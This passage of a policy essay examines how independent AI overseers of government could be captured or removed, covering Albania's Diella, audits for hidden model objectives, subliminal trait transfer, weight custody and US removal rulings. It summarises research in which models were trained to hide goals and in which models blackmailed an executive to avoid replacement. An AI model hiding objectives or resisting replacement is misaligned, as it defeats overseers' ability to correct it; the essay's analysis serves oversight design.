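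It is unclear who would answer for a bad decision. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to the Tirana Times. But ABC Color reports that nobody ever named a person legally responsible for its decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, had AKSHI's director and deputy director placed under house arrest. They allege that the two women rigged tenders in favour of a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises a report on the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP). The two are charged with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The alleged kickbacks include cash hidden in wine boxes. Two owners of technology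 companies also face charges. None of the four had been indicted by August 2026, though authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* reports that by September the investigation covered 19 procurement procedures with a combined budget of about €59 million, and that both former AKSHI officials deny the charges. The investigation was still open in November, when the former director was reporting to prosecutors under a court order, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*.

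Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing, so the case isn't an example of a captured AI system. But it does show that calling a system incorruptible means little when other people control its layers. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told OCCRP, according to 24 ore, that even the most advanced system depends on the people who build it, supply its data, maintain it and check its results.

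A year after its appointment, Diella also had very little power to misuse. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded in September 2026 that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that officials had only just finished drafting the project's technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. Another expert, Ilir Kristaqi, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

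In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Under the plan he set out in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would give officials a virtual file on each bidder, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer had to collect certificates. It would also supervise technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Humans would still make the decisions, a large retreat from the promise that Diella would award every contract.

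Human decisions would offer less protection than they appear to if officials relied on files the system prepared. Someone who could edit a register the system uses might get a bidder disqualified by recording a tax debt that didn't exist. They wouldn't need to alter the model, and the official who signed the decision would have followed the rules.

Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, on 17 November, according to Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026). Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports his view that the two systems together would have much greater control over procurement. Gjoni would be a useful check only if a different body ran it, since anyone able to change both systems could make them agree.

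His other promise, that losing bidders could check the whole process by hand, was more useful, but it relies on losers who dare to complain. SPAK alleges that the suspects used violence and intimidation to make rival companies withdraw their appeals over AKSHI tenders. In one case, which has not gone to trial, a technology entrepreneur says men put a hood over his head in August 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped complaints about more than a dozen tenders. 24 ore reports that prosecutors suspect the same criminal group of organising the kidnapping.

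### A constitution that its author can revise

The written principles closest to what a guardian would need come from an AI company. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and behaviour the company tries to train into its models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

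Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order, so it wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power requires.

To judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately, Claude should consider the method they are using, such as an election or fraud, whether courts, voters or a free press could still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Most cases call for judgement, but the document absolutely forbids helping with the most extreme attempts.

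A guardian trained on these principles would have good grounds to block the minister's dismissal of the electoral commission. It would offer weaker protection against Anthropic, which wrote the constitution, trains the models on it and says it expects to revise it. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine Anthropic's ability to correct or retrain it. If Claude believed that Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping, but it still shouldn't deceive anyone, sabotage anything or resist retraining. For example, if the company's leaders asked for help with a coup, Claude should refuse, but it shouldn't resist if they then retrained it to help.

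There is a good argument for this. Training is imperfect, and a model with bad values may be just as certain as a model with good values that its overseers are wrong. If models resisted correction whenever they were certain, nobody could fix the dangerous ones. But this is only a reason for a model to accept correction from someone, not for the company that sells it to be the only one able to correct it. That arrangement would be plainly unsuitable for a guardian that reviews the company's AI agents.

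Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms meant to stop its official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways. Outsiders have little way to judge how well these would constrain the company's leadership. The January text also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a purpose-built guardian might need its own principles.

### Finding a hidden objective

Inspectors could test a guardian instead of trusting its published principles. But ordinary testing is weak against rare failures. If a guardian passes N independent tests without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about

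3/N

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 10,000 perfect answers, a guardian that reviews a million cases a year could still get 300 of them wrong. Even this limit assumes that the tests resemble the real cases. A hidden loyalty that mattered only in unusual circumstances might never appear in testing.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tried a more searching kind of inspection in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the planted-goal experiment that Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman cite. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to please reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, by exploiting their flaws. They wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model to exploit most of them. The model also exploited the rest, which suggested that it had learned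 a general objective rather than just a list of habits. They also trained it to keep the objective secret.

Four teams had three days to find the objective. The three successful teams, which had the model's weights and training data, studied its internal activity, tried to provoke revealing answers and searched the data for clues. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed.

There were only four teams, so differences in skill may explain part of the result. The task was also easier than a real investigation in one important way, because the training data contained documents about the flaws that the model exploited, whereas a company that had planted a loyalty could hand over incomplete data. But a court or regulator could give auditors much longer than three days.

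Automated auditors could make it practical to repeat inspections after each update. Anthropic researchers built one in 2025 and tested it on the same model with the hidden objective. Single investigations found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised that to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, later extended the test to 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked directly. The researchers then gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. Tools that worked well on their own often did little to help the investigator, which performed best when other AI models wrote many varied questions for it to ask the model being tested. The results also depended heavily on how a model had been trained. Behaviour learned from examples was harder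 to uncover than behaviour learned from descriptive documents, and extra training against confession made it harder still.

Good questions may achieve more than the fourth team's failure in the 2025 experiment suggested, or current automated investigators may be bad at using internal evidence. Either way, the results depend heavily on how the model acquired the hidden behaviour, and a guardian's auditors wouldn't know that. An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something, especially if the company under suspicion decided what the auditors could see.

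### Traits that pass between related models

Auditors who read every line of a guardian's training data could still miss a bias in it. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, reports that one model can pass preferences and harmful tendencies to another through data that doesn't mention them. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They threw out anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a second model on the rest. After this training, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

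The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model, and a little algebra shows why. Let θ stand for the base model's weights and δ for the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ + δ. The student starts at θ and learns to copy the teacher's answers to some set of questions. Let J be the matrix that describes how those answers respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

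ηJᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

which is never negative. So copying the teacher on *any* subject tends to pull the student towards the teacher's trait, and never directly away from it, as long as the steps are small. A student with a different base model has different weights, so δ has no corresponding meaning for it and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this result.

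Developers often train new models on text that older models have written. If a guardian's trainer used examples from a biased model built on the same base model, the guardian could absorb the bias even if every example looked fair. This could happen by accident. Taking the examples from people or from an unrelated model would partly address the problem, but the trainer would need to know where each example came from. Experiments on this effect used simple traits, and it isn't known how well something as specific as deference to one minister would pass between models. A panel of guardians built on the same base model would also share this weakness.

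### Dividing the layers

The most obvious protection is to have one organisation train a guardian and another operate it. The trainer would hand over the finished model and lose access to it, and the operator could run the model but not retrain it. Someone who captured either organisation would control only some layers. The two would also need to answer to different people. Albania would gain very little by moving Diella's training to a second agency that also reported to the prime minister.

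Separating the trainer from the operator makes mistakes harder to fix. After a bad decision, the trainer could blame the operator's instructions and the operator could blame the model. The charter would have to let an investigator examine both and rerun the case, changing only the instructions or only the model each time.

Publishing a guardian's principles helps outsiders recognise decisions that depart from them, provided the principles are as concrete as a rule against a central bank lending to the treasury. "Halt the dismissal of an election official unless a court has ordered it" is concrete enough, while "respect legitimate authority" is too vague. Publishing the guardian's standing instructions would also help, though people trying to misuse it could then word their requests to fit.

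*Signed and logged changes* could come close to proving that the guardian is running on the published text, which publication alone doesn't do. A standard calculation turns any file into a short code called a hash, and changing a single letter or weight produces a completely different hash. The guardian's machines would load a model or a set of instructions only if, for example, both the trainer and the governors had signed its hash. Every change would go into a public log that nobody could edit without others noticing, and each decision would be labelled with the hashes of the model and instructions behind it. An operator who changed the instructions for two hours would leave two entries in the log. Because software would enforce the review rule, it would be harder to bypass than the procedure at xAI.

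Someone still has to check that the machines obey these rules. Some chips can produce a signed statement of the software they are running, but relying on it means trusting the chip's maker and the physical security of the data centre. A more basic limitation is that the log shows only that the weights changed, not what the change does.

A waiting period would give people time to find out how a change affects a guardian's behavior. Ordinary changes might take effect only after 30 days. During that time, independent testers would run the old and new versions on the same cases and publish the differences. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so the charter could allow them immediately and cancel them after a week unless the testers agreed. Anyone trying to capture the guardian would call their change urgent, and a week is long enough to dismiss an electoral commission, so the charter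 could also bar the guardian from approving anything irreversible during that week.

*Outside custody of the weights* would deal more directly with secret retraining. An independent custodian would hold the approved copy, load it onto the guardian's machines and keep the operator from altering it. The custodian could also run the sealed copy that auditors need to check the working one, and use it to restore the guardian after any tampering.

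The custodian then becomes worth capturing. If five people each held part of the key that unlocks the weights, and any three could use it together, two corrupt keyholders could not release the weights on their own. But three who refused or couldn't be reached could block a necessary repair. Someone who stole the weights could also test requests on the copy before making them to the real guardian.

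If companies refused to hand over the weights of a leading model, the governors could choose a model with openly published weights, which anyone can store and inspect. However, that model might be less capable, and anyone trying to capture the guardian would have a copy to practise on. Custody would also preserve any bias already in the model, so auditors would need to examine the weights and training data before the custodian sealed them. Only the company that made the base model can supply its complete training data.

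## Who could retire or replace a guardian?

A minister who cannot influence a guardian's selection, budget or training can still try to get rid of it. After a refusal, the minister might call the guardian faulty or out of date and replace it with a more agreeable system. Human overseers usually rely on for-cause removal rules, which let a government dismiss them only on stated grounds such as neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court removed that protection from one regulator, and by implication from most others, but kept it for the central bank by a single vote.

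### Two rulings on one day

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. President Trump fired her in March 2025 without alleging any of these, telling her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

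Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC's work administering some 80 statutes is the essence of executing the law, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Constitution gives executive power to the president, so in his view the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that the majority had turned the president's duty to see the laws faithfully executed into a licence to defy them.

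The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous decision from 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired an FTC commissioner over policy, and the Court held that Congress could forbid such firings because the commission's work resembled a court's or a legislature's more than a government department's. Congress later created many other agencies in the belief that it could protect their members in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that more recent cases had already narrowed the 1935 decision.

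The same law still caps each party at three of the FTC's five seats. But a president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Trump fired both Democrats in 2025, and only Republicans remained when the Court ruled.

Lisa Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, whose board members serve fourteen-year terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". In August 2025 a housing official accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump demanded her resignation on social media and five days later announced that he had fired her for cause. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. Cook denied fraud and sued, and the lower courts let her stay in office while her case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, but the Court refused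 by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

Roberts wrote this opinion too. He rejected three of the government's arguments because accepting any one of them would have made governors dismissible at will:

- that courts cannot review the president's view of what counts as cause
- that cause covers almost any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence
- that a court cannot keep a dismissed governor in office while it hears her case

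Roberts set what he called a substantial threshold for cause. Courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the job, and whether it shows that the person is unfit or only gives the president an excuse to find someone "more congenial". If any misstep were enough, he argued, governors would have that in mind when they voted.

The decision was based on procedure. Rulings from 1901 and 1903 had required notice and a hearing before dismissing an officer who serves a fixed, protected term. The hearing can be brief and entirely in writing, but the president owed Cook at least an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A post saying "Cook must resign, now!!!" provided none of these.

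Roberts used history to explain why a Fed governor could be protected from removal when an FTC commissioner could not. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 under directors accountable only to private shareholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed and could remove only five of the 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and that the Fed continues that tradition.

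Four justices dissented. Clarence Thomas argued that the statute doesn't mention notice or a hearing, that the mortgage allegations were sufficient cause, and that the two early banks, unlike the Fed, had no regulatory role. He would have struck down the Fed's removal protection as well if he had to reach the constitutional question. Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, objected to settling so many new questions on an undeveloped record. Amy Coney Barrett thought that the Fed's constitutional status was outside the case, and that a few paragraphs of history did not resolve the "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

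The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether the allegations, if true, would justify firing her. It also didn't fully define cause. The trial judge had held that only conduct in office counts, but the majority's looser test could also cover earlier conduct that is serious enough and relevant to the job. *Slaughter* leaves open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court.

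### Trying again

The majority expressly left the president free to try again to remove Cook. Trump called the ruling "strictly procedural" and promised to act immediately, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job for now* (2026). On 5 August a White House official sent Cook a letter setting out the allegations and giving her three weeks to respond. The letter followed the opinion closely, as CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026) shows. In it, the official described the letter as the notice the Court had required and claimed a "distinct nexus" between care in financial matters and a governor's duties.

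Cook's lawyers replied on the day of the deadline. They called the wording on one mortgage form an inadvertent oversight and said that she had told the lender the property was a second home. They added that nobody had accused her of getting a better interest rate, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook pushes back on Trump firing threat*.

In October Trump appointed a committee to investigate the allegations and advise him on whether there was cause. It scheduled a closed, four-hour hearing at the White House for 5 November, two days after the congressional elections, as The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports. Cook could bring a lawyer and present evidence. She would have until 10 November to add a written response, according to Anews' *Trump renews push to oust Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The trial judge had given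 both sides until 6 November to propose how her original lawsuit should proceed.

The procedure has helped Cook. She has kept her seat and her vote for more than a year after the president announced that she was fired, and she has put her defence on record. Most of the other agency heads Trump dismissed got neither a hearing nor their jobs back while they sued. But the president chose the members of Cook's committee and will decide what to do with its advice. The courts would then have to judge whether his reasons amount to cause, which they haven't yet decided.

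If Cook leaves the Fed's board, Trump's appointees will gain a majority, according to the Associated Press' *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her* (2026). Her term runs until 2038. The Fed's staggered terms are supposed to delay a president's control of the board, but one well-timed removal could undo most of that delay.

### A protection that rests on history

Until 29 June 2026, FTC commissioners' protection from removal rested on a statute and 91 years of precedent. Fed governors kept their protection because Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, the only two justices in both majorities, accepted an analogy between the Fed and two banks that closed in the nineteenth century. Their reading of history may well be right, but four of their colleagues declined to sign it, and a later court could revise it as this one revised *Humphrey's Executor*.

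The governors of an AI guardian in the United States would have weaker protection from dismissal than the Fed's. The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court might look for founding-era precedents when it considers whether other officials are protected, and an AI guardian has none. A guardian that can halt a government agency's action arguably exercises executive power. If so, *Slaughter* would let the president dismiss its governors at will. Congress couldn't easily solve this by reserving the power of removal for itself, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

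Congress could try to place the guardian inside the Fed so that the Fed's protection would cover it too. Roberts seems to have anticipated something like this, since he wrote in a footnote that the majority was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed extra regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy.

Federal judges might be better governors. The Constitution itself gives them life tenure, and they already approve some government actions in advance, such as searches. But the president nominates them, and few have the expertise to supervise an AI system. A constitutional amendment could settle the matter more directly, but it might never pass.

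The treaties of the European Union protect the independence of the European Central Bank and the national central banks in its system, and every member state must agree to any change in those treaties. Judges still interpret them, but they have less to infer when a rule states who may dismiss a central bank governor and on what grounds. The drafters of a guardian's charter would do well to specify the permitted grounds for dismissal, the procedure, and who decides, instead of leaving a court to define "cause" after the first dismissal.

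### Tenure for something that goes out of date

Even the strongest tenure would protect only part of a guardian. Cook can learn about a new financial product and go on serving, but a frozen model can't keep up with the AI agents it reviews as their developers improve them. Within a few years those agents might use methods the guardian doesn't recognise, or find arguments that reliably persuade it. So tenure has to cover three things that last for very different lengths of time.

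| What could have tenure | Suitable length | Who might end it early |
|---|---|---|
| The institution, meaning its seat on the panel, mandate and powers | Indefinite | A legislature that amends the charter |
| The governors | Many years, with staggered terms | Whoever can dismiss them |
| The model version | Perhaps a year | Whoever can install a new one |

The charter could say that the guardian lasts for fourteen years, like a Fed governor's term. If the operator replaces the model every year, that charter covers about fourteen selections. Suppose that a captor succeeds in any one selection with probability 5%. The chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen is

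1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

With five guardians, 40 model selections would take place during a leader's eight years in office, compared with two appointments of governors under long staggered terms.

Frequent replacement also has an advantage, because it can throw out a captured version. Let q be the chance that a captor controls a new version when the old one was sound, and s the chance when the old one was already captured. If x is the long-run share of time that the guardian spends captured, then x = sx + q(1 − x), which gives

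x = q / (q + 1 − s)

If every selection is a fresh start, s equals q and the guardian spends 5% of its time captured, the same average as with a single selection for all fourteen years. If s is 80%, the share rises to 20%. s could be that high if the outgoing model wrote training examples for its successor or graded the candidates for the governors. The outgoing model should therefore have no part in making or choosing its successor.

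The 5% is invented, and the average doesn't show how much the timing of a capture matters. A captor planning a coup might need only one captured version in the month of a disputed election, rather than fourteen years of control.

Frequent replacement also makes the courts less able to protect a guardian. William Humphrey, the commissioner whom Roosevelt fired in 1933, died before his case was over, and the executor of his estate won only his back pay. A judge kept Cook in office during her lawsuit, but the Supreme Court's ruling on procedure still came ten months after her dismissal. If a guardian's governors sued over the removal of a model, they might win at about the time the model was due to retire anyway. A court order would have to arrive within days to be of much use. It would also have to govern who picks the successor, since reinstating an obsolete version would be a poor remedy.

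### How companies retire models

AI companies often retire models, and they make the decision themselves. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and retired it a year later. At that pace, a guardian that depended on a company's commercial service would have to be replaced seven to fourteen times in fourteen years, even if its governors were happy with the version they had. Anthropic gives customers who build on its models at least 60 days' notice before it retires one.

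OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users who had grown attached to the older model complained, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from the app for good in February 2026. A guardian might also acquire defenders, though the people most reluctant to lose it could be the officials whose requests it usually approves.

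Companies retire models mostly to free computing power and engineers' time. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a guardian's refusal had led a company to retire it sooner, just as they would with a price rise or a shortage of machines.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. One of its reasons was that Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, so making retirement less final might make them safer.

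With preserved weights, auditors could rerun a guardian's old decision years later to see whether a bias had affected it. However, Anthropic's promise is voluntary, and the company holds the copies. Keeping a model usable is also much harder than storing its weights, because it requires suitable hardware and the same surrounding software and tools. An outside custodian should keep all of these for a guardian, and the charter should forbid anyone to delete a retired version while any of its decisions can still be challenged.

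### A government drops its supplier

A government can also remove a model by ending its relationship with the company that makes it. The United States did this in 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

Anthropic held one of the AI contracts the Pentagon had signed in 2025, and its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to agree, and its chief executive refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage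 American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night and said it contained similar limits.

The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found it likely that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising its position. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In mid-April other agencies could go back to using Claude, but the company was still excluded from defence contracts, and neither court had reached a final judgment.

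The department had a reasonable argument. Military commanders answer to an elected president and to Congress, and a private company's terms of service are an odd place to settle what the armed forces may do. That is a reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't explain why the government also tried to end the company's work for other agencies.

Claude was not a guardian, and Anthropic's limits were contract terms, which could not halt anything. Forethought notes that companies are badly placed to police how governments use their models, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Even so, a limit the government disliked was enough to end the relationship within days. Forethought also mentions reports that the US military had used Claude in its raid in Venezuela and to help with targeting in Iran. Heavy use of a model evidently doesn't protect its supplier, though it may be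 why the department needed a phase-out period.

A minister could use the same method against a guardian. If the charter forbids dismissing the guardian without cause, the minister might declare its supplier a security risk and forbid the operator to deal with that supplier. This could stop the guardian without formally removing it. To prevent this, the charter could treat any order that stops a guardian from running as a removal, subject to the same grounds and procedure. The governors would also need a permanent licence to the weights and a copy held by an outside party, so that they could keep running the approved version after a break with the supplier. They would still need a new supplier within a year or so. OpenAI's quick agreement suggests that a government can easily find a willing replacement when several companies want its business, and the replacement would know why its predecessor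 had lost the work.

### Suspend quickly, replace slowly

Sometimes a guardian has to be stopped immediately. A hacker might discover a phrase that makes it approve anything, or an update might make it refuse every request, including the transfer of power to a newly elected government. Three months of hearings would be too slow. But if an official can remove a guardian in an afternoon by alleging a defect, a minister with something to hide could invent one.

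Suspending a guardian is separate from replacing it, however, and a captor usually wants to replace it. How much a suspension alone would help the captor depends on how the voting rule counts the empty seat. The table shows, for a captor who gets honest guardians suspended, how many of the remaining ones the captor must control to push through or block an action.

| Honest guardians suspended | Always three approvals: to push through / to block | Majority of those still serving: to push through / to block |
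|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| 1 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 2 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| 3 | impossible / 0 | 2 / 1 |

A fixed threshold of three approvals is safer against a captor trying to push an action through, because suspending honest guardians never makes approval easier. If a majority of those still serving were enough, a captor who controlled two guardians could suspend two others and then approve anything. But under a fixed threshold, suspensions, like vacancies, make blocking easier, so an outgoing leader who suspended three guardians could stall a lawful handover. Allowing only one suspension at a time would limit this risk, and a court could authorise a second if two guardians failed together.

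*Suspension with automatic review* would let a small group, perhaps any two governors of other guardians, stop a guardian immediately. The suspension would end after, say, fourteen days unless a separate body confirmed it. The charter should also forbid a new suspension on the same evidence, because someone who loses once may follow the procedure better the next time, as Trump's second attempt to remove Cook shows.

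A Latvian case shows both sides of the difficulty. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency arrested the governor of the central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of bribery and barred him from his duties. A year later the EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban because Latvia hadn't produced enough evidence of misconduct. But in 2023 a Latvian trial court convicted him of taking a bribe. The suspension may have been justified, but the government kept a protected official out of office for months without proving it. Reviewers of an AI guardian could often learn sooner whether a suspension was justified, because they could rerun the disputed cases on a sealed copy within hours.

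*Removal by a body other than the selector* stops whoever chose a guardian from punishing it for an unwelcome decision. For example, the president appoints the head of Congress's audit office, the GAO, for fifteen years, but only Congress can start a removal. This protection fails if one party controls both bodies. It can also keep a bad guardian in place if the removing body likes its decisions. The body that removes a guardian should have no say in choosing its successor, or it would have a reason to find fault.

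Under *overlap*, the old and new versions of a guardian would serve together for a while, and their seat would count as an approval only if both approved. A captor who had installed a lenient successor wouldn't benefit until the overlap ended. If the operator replaced each of the five guardians once a year on a different date, a handover would begin about every ten weeks, so each could overlap for eight weeks without two handovers coinciding. If the new version would decide one case in a hundred differently, 40 live cases during the overlap would reveal a difference only 33% of the time. Rerunning 300 archived cases would reveal one 95% of the time, as long as the new version's trainers hadn't seen those cases. A patient captor could train the successor to agree with the old version until a certain date, and the only defence against that is an audit of the weights and training data.

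Overlap can also be used to apply Roberts's test for pretext. If a minister wants a guardian removed for a security flaw, the replacement should fix the flaw and otherwise make much the same decisions. If it also approves dismissals that the old guardian refused, the removal looks like an attempt to get a more congenial guardian.

*Fixed expiry* would retire each version on a date set before it started work, whatever it had decided. Nobody could then retire a version early after a refusal. Economists count changes of central bank governor as a warning sign, but fixed expiry would remove the main reason to count changes of version that way. A captor could still plan around the dates, so none should fall near an election. The charter must also cover what happens if no successor is ready. At the Fed, a governor whose term has ended stays until the next one takes office. If a guardian did the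 same, a government that liked the old version could keep it by obstructing every candidate. Allowing a single three-month extension, and then leaving the seat empty, would limit what anyone could gain by delaying.

These designs work better together than separately. A charter could use fixed yearly expiry and an overlap for routine changes, and quick suspension for emergencies. It could also let a separate body remove a guardian early, but only after notice and a hearing. The combination is slow and somewhat expensive, and it depends on the country having at least one body the captor doesn't control.

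### Why a guardian can't judge its own removal

Those deciding whether to retire or replace a guardian might consult the guardian. It has more information about its own decisions than anyone else does, and its purpose is to detect attempts to weaken oversight, including attempts to remove it unfairly.

The trouble is that a sound guardian and a defective one would probably give the same answer. Suppose that 5% of guardians accused of a defect really have one, that a sound guardian declares itself sound 99% of the time, and that a defective one does so 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a guardian is defective after it has declared itself sound is

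(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.8%

If the guardian denies being captured, its answer is close to useless, because it lowers the estimated chance of capture from 5% to 4.8%. A confession would be more informative, but a captor who could change the guardian's instructions could make an honest guardian confess.

There is also some evidence that AI systems try to avoid replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model that evening and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of the runs, and several other companies' models did so in most of theirs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Newer models may behave better in this test, because the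 scenario is public and developers can train against it. But a guardian with a veto over its own removal could avoid replacement much more easily than by blackmail.

The other four guardians are not much better placed to decide. They might share the accused guardian's base model, and therefore its defect. If a captor already controlled three of the five, a power to expel the other two would complete the capture. All five could still report suspected faults and supply evidence, and the accused guardian's decision logs would be more useful than its self-assessment. Its human governors should answer the charges on its behalf, and people other than those governors should decide whether to retire or replace it.

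## Can an overseer stay independent of the company it depends on for access?

Even a guardian that nobody can dismiss, defund or retrain depends on others for information. The company or ministry it reviews usually holds the records and employs the people who understand them, so it can bias the guardian's decisions without breaking any rule, and sometimes without meaning to.

### Capture without a bribe

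In the standard account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. An industry wants things only the state can provide, such as barriers against new competitors, while politicians want votes and money. The industry tends to win because it has few members and each has a lot at stake. Suppose a lax safety rule costs ten million people $5 each and saves five companies $10 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly anyone will spend time opposing it to save $5.

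In one test of his theory, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where farms had more trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried freight long distances and so lost less of it to trucks. The pattern fits his theory, but it doesn't show that the public was worse off, since heavier trucks may also have made food cheaper.

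Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars had become too quick to diagnose capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry deliberately tried to cause this, in a way that could plausibly have worked

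A regulator may agree with a company because it heard a good argument, or miss a fraud because it is short of staff, so neither proves capture. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good but less than it should.

Their requirement of intent is too strict for a guardian. If a guardian keeps misreading cases in a company's favour, the harm is the same whether or not the company planned it. The other two requirements are worth keeping, because without them any decision a company liked would count as capture.

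A company can influence its overseer through information, careers or a shared outlook. For example, suppose a company has 1,000 logs of its AI agents' work, and ten of them show an agent evading its controls. An overseer who picks 200 logs at random has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the company may first remove eight of the ten because they contain trade secrets, the chance falls to 36%. An overseer who sees neither of the remaining two can truthfully report that it chose 200 logs itself and found no evasion.

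### Boeing and the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades because it can't employ enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft. It used to appoint those engineers itself, but from 2009 Boeing chose its own under a programme that let a unit inside the company certify that designs met the FAA's rules. The engineers acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, and a little over 40 FAA staff supervised them.

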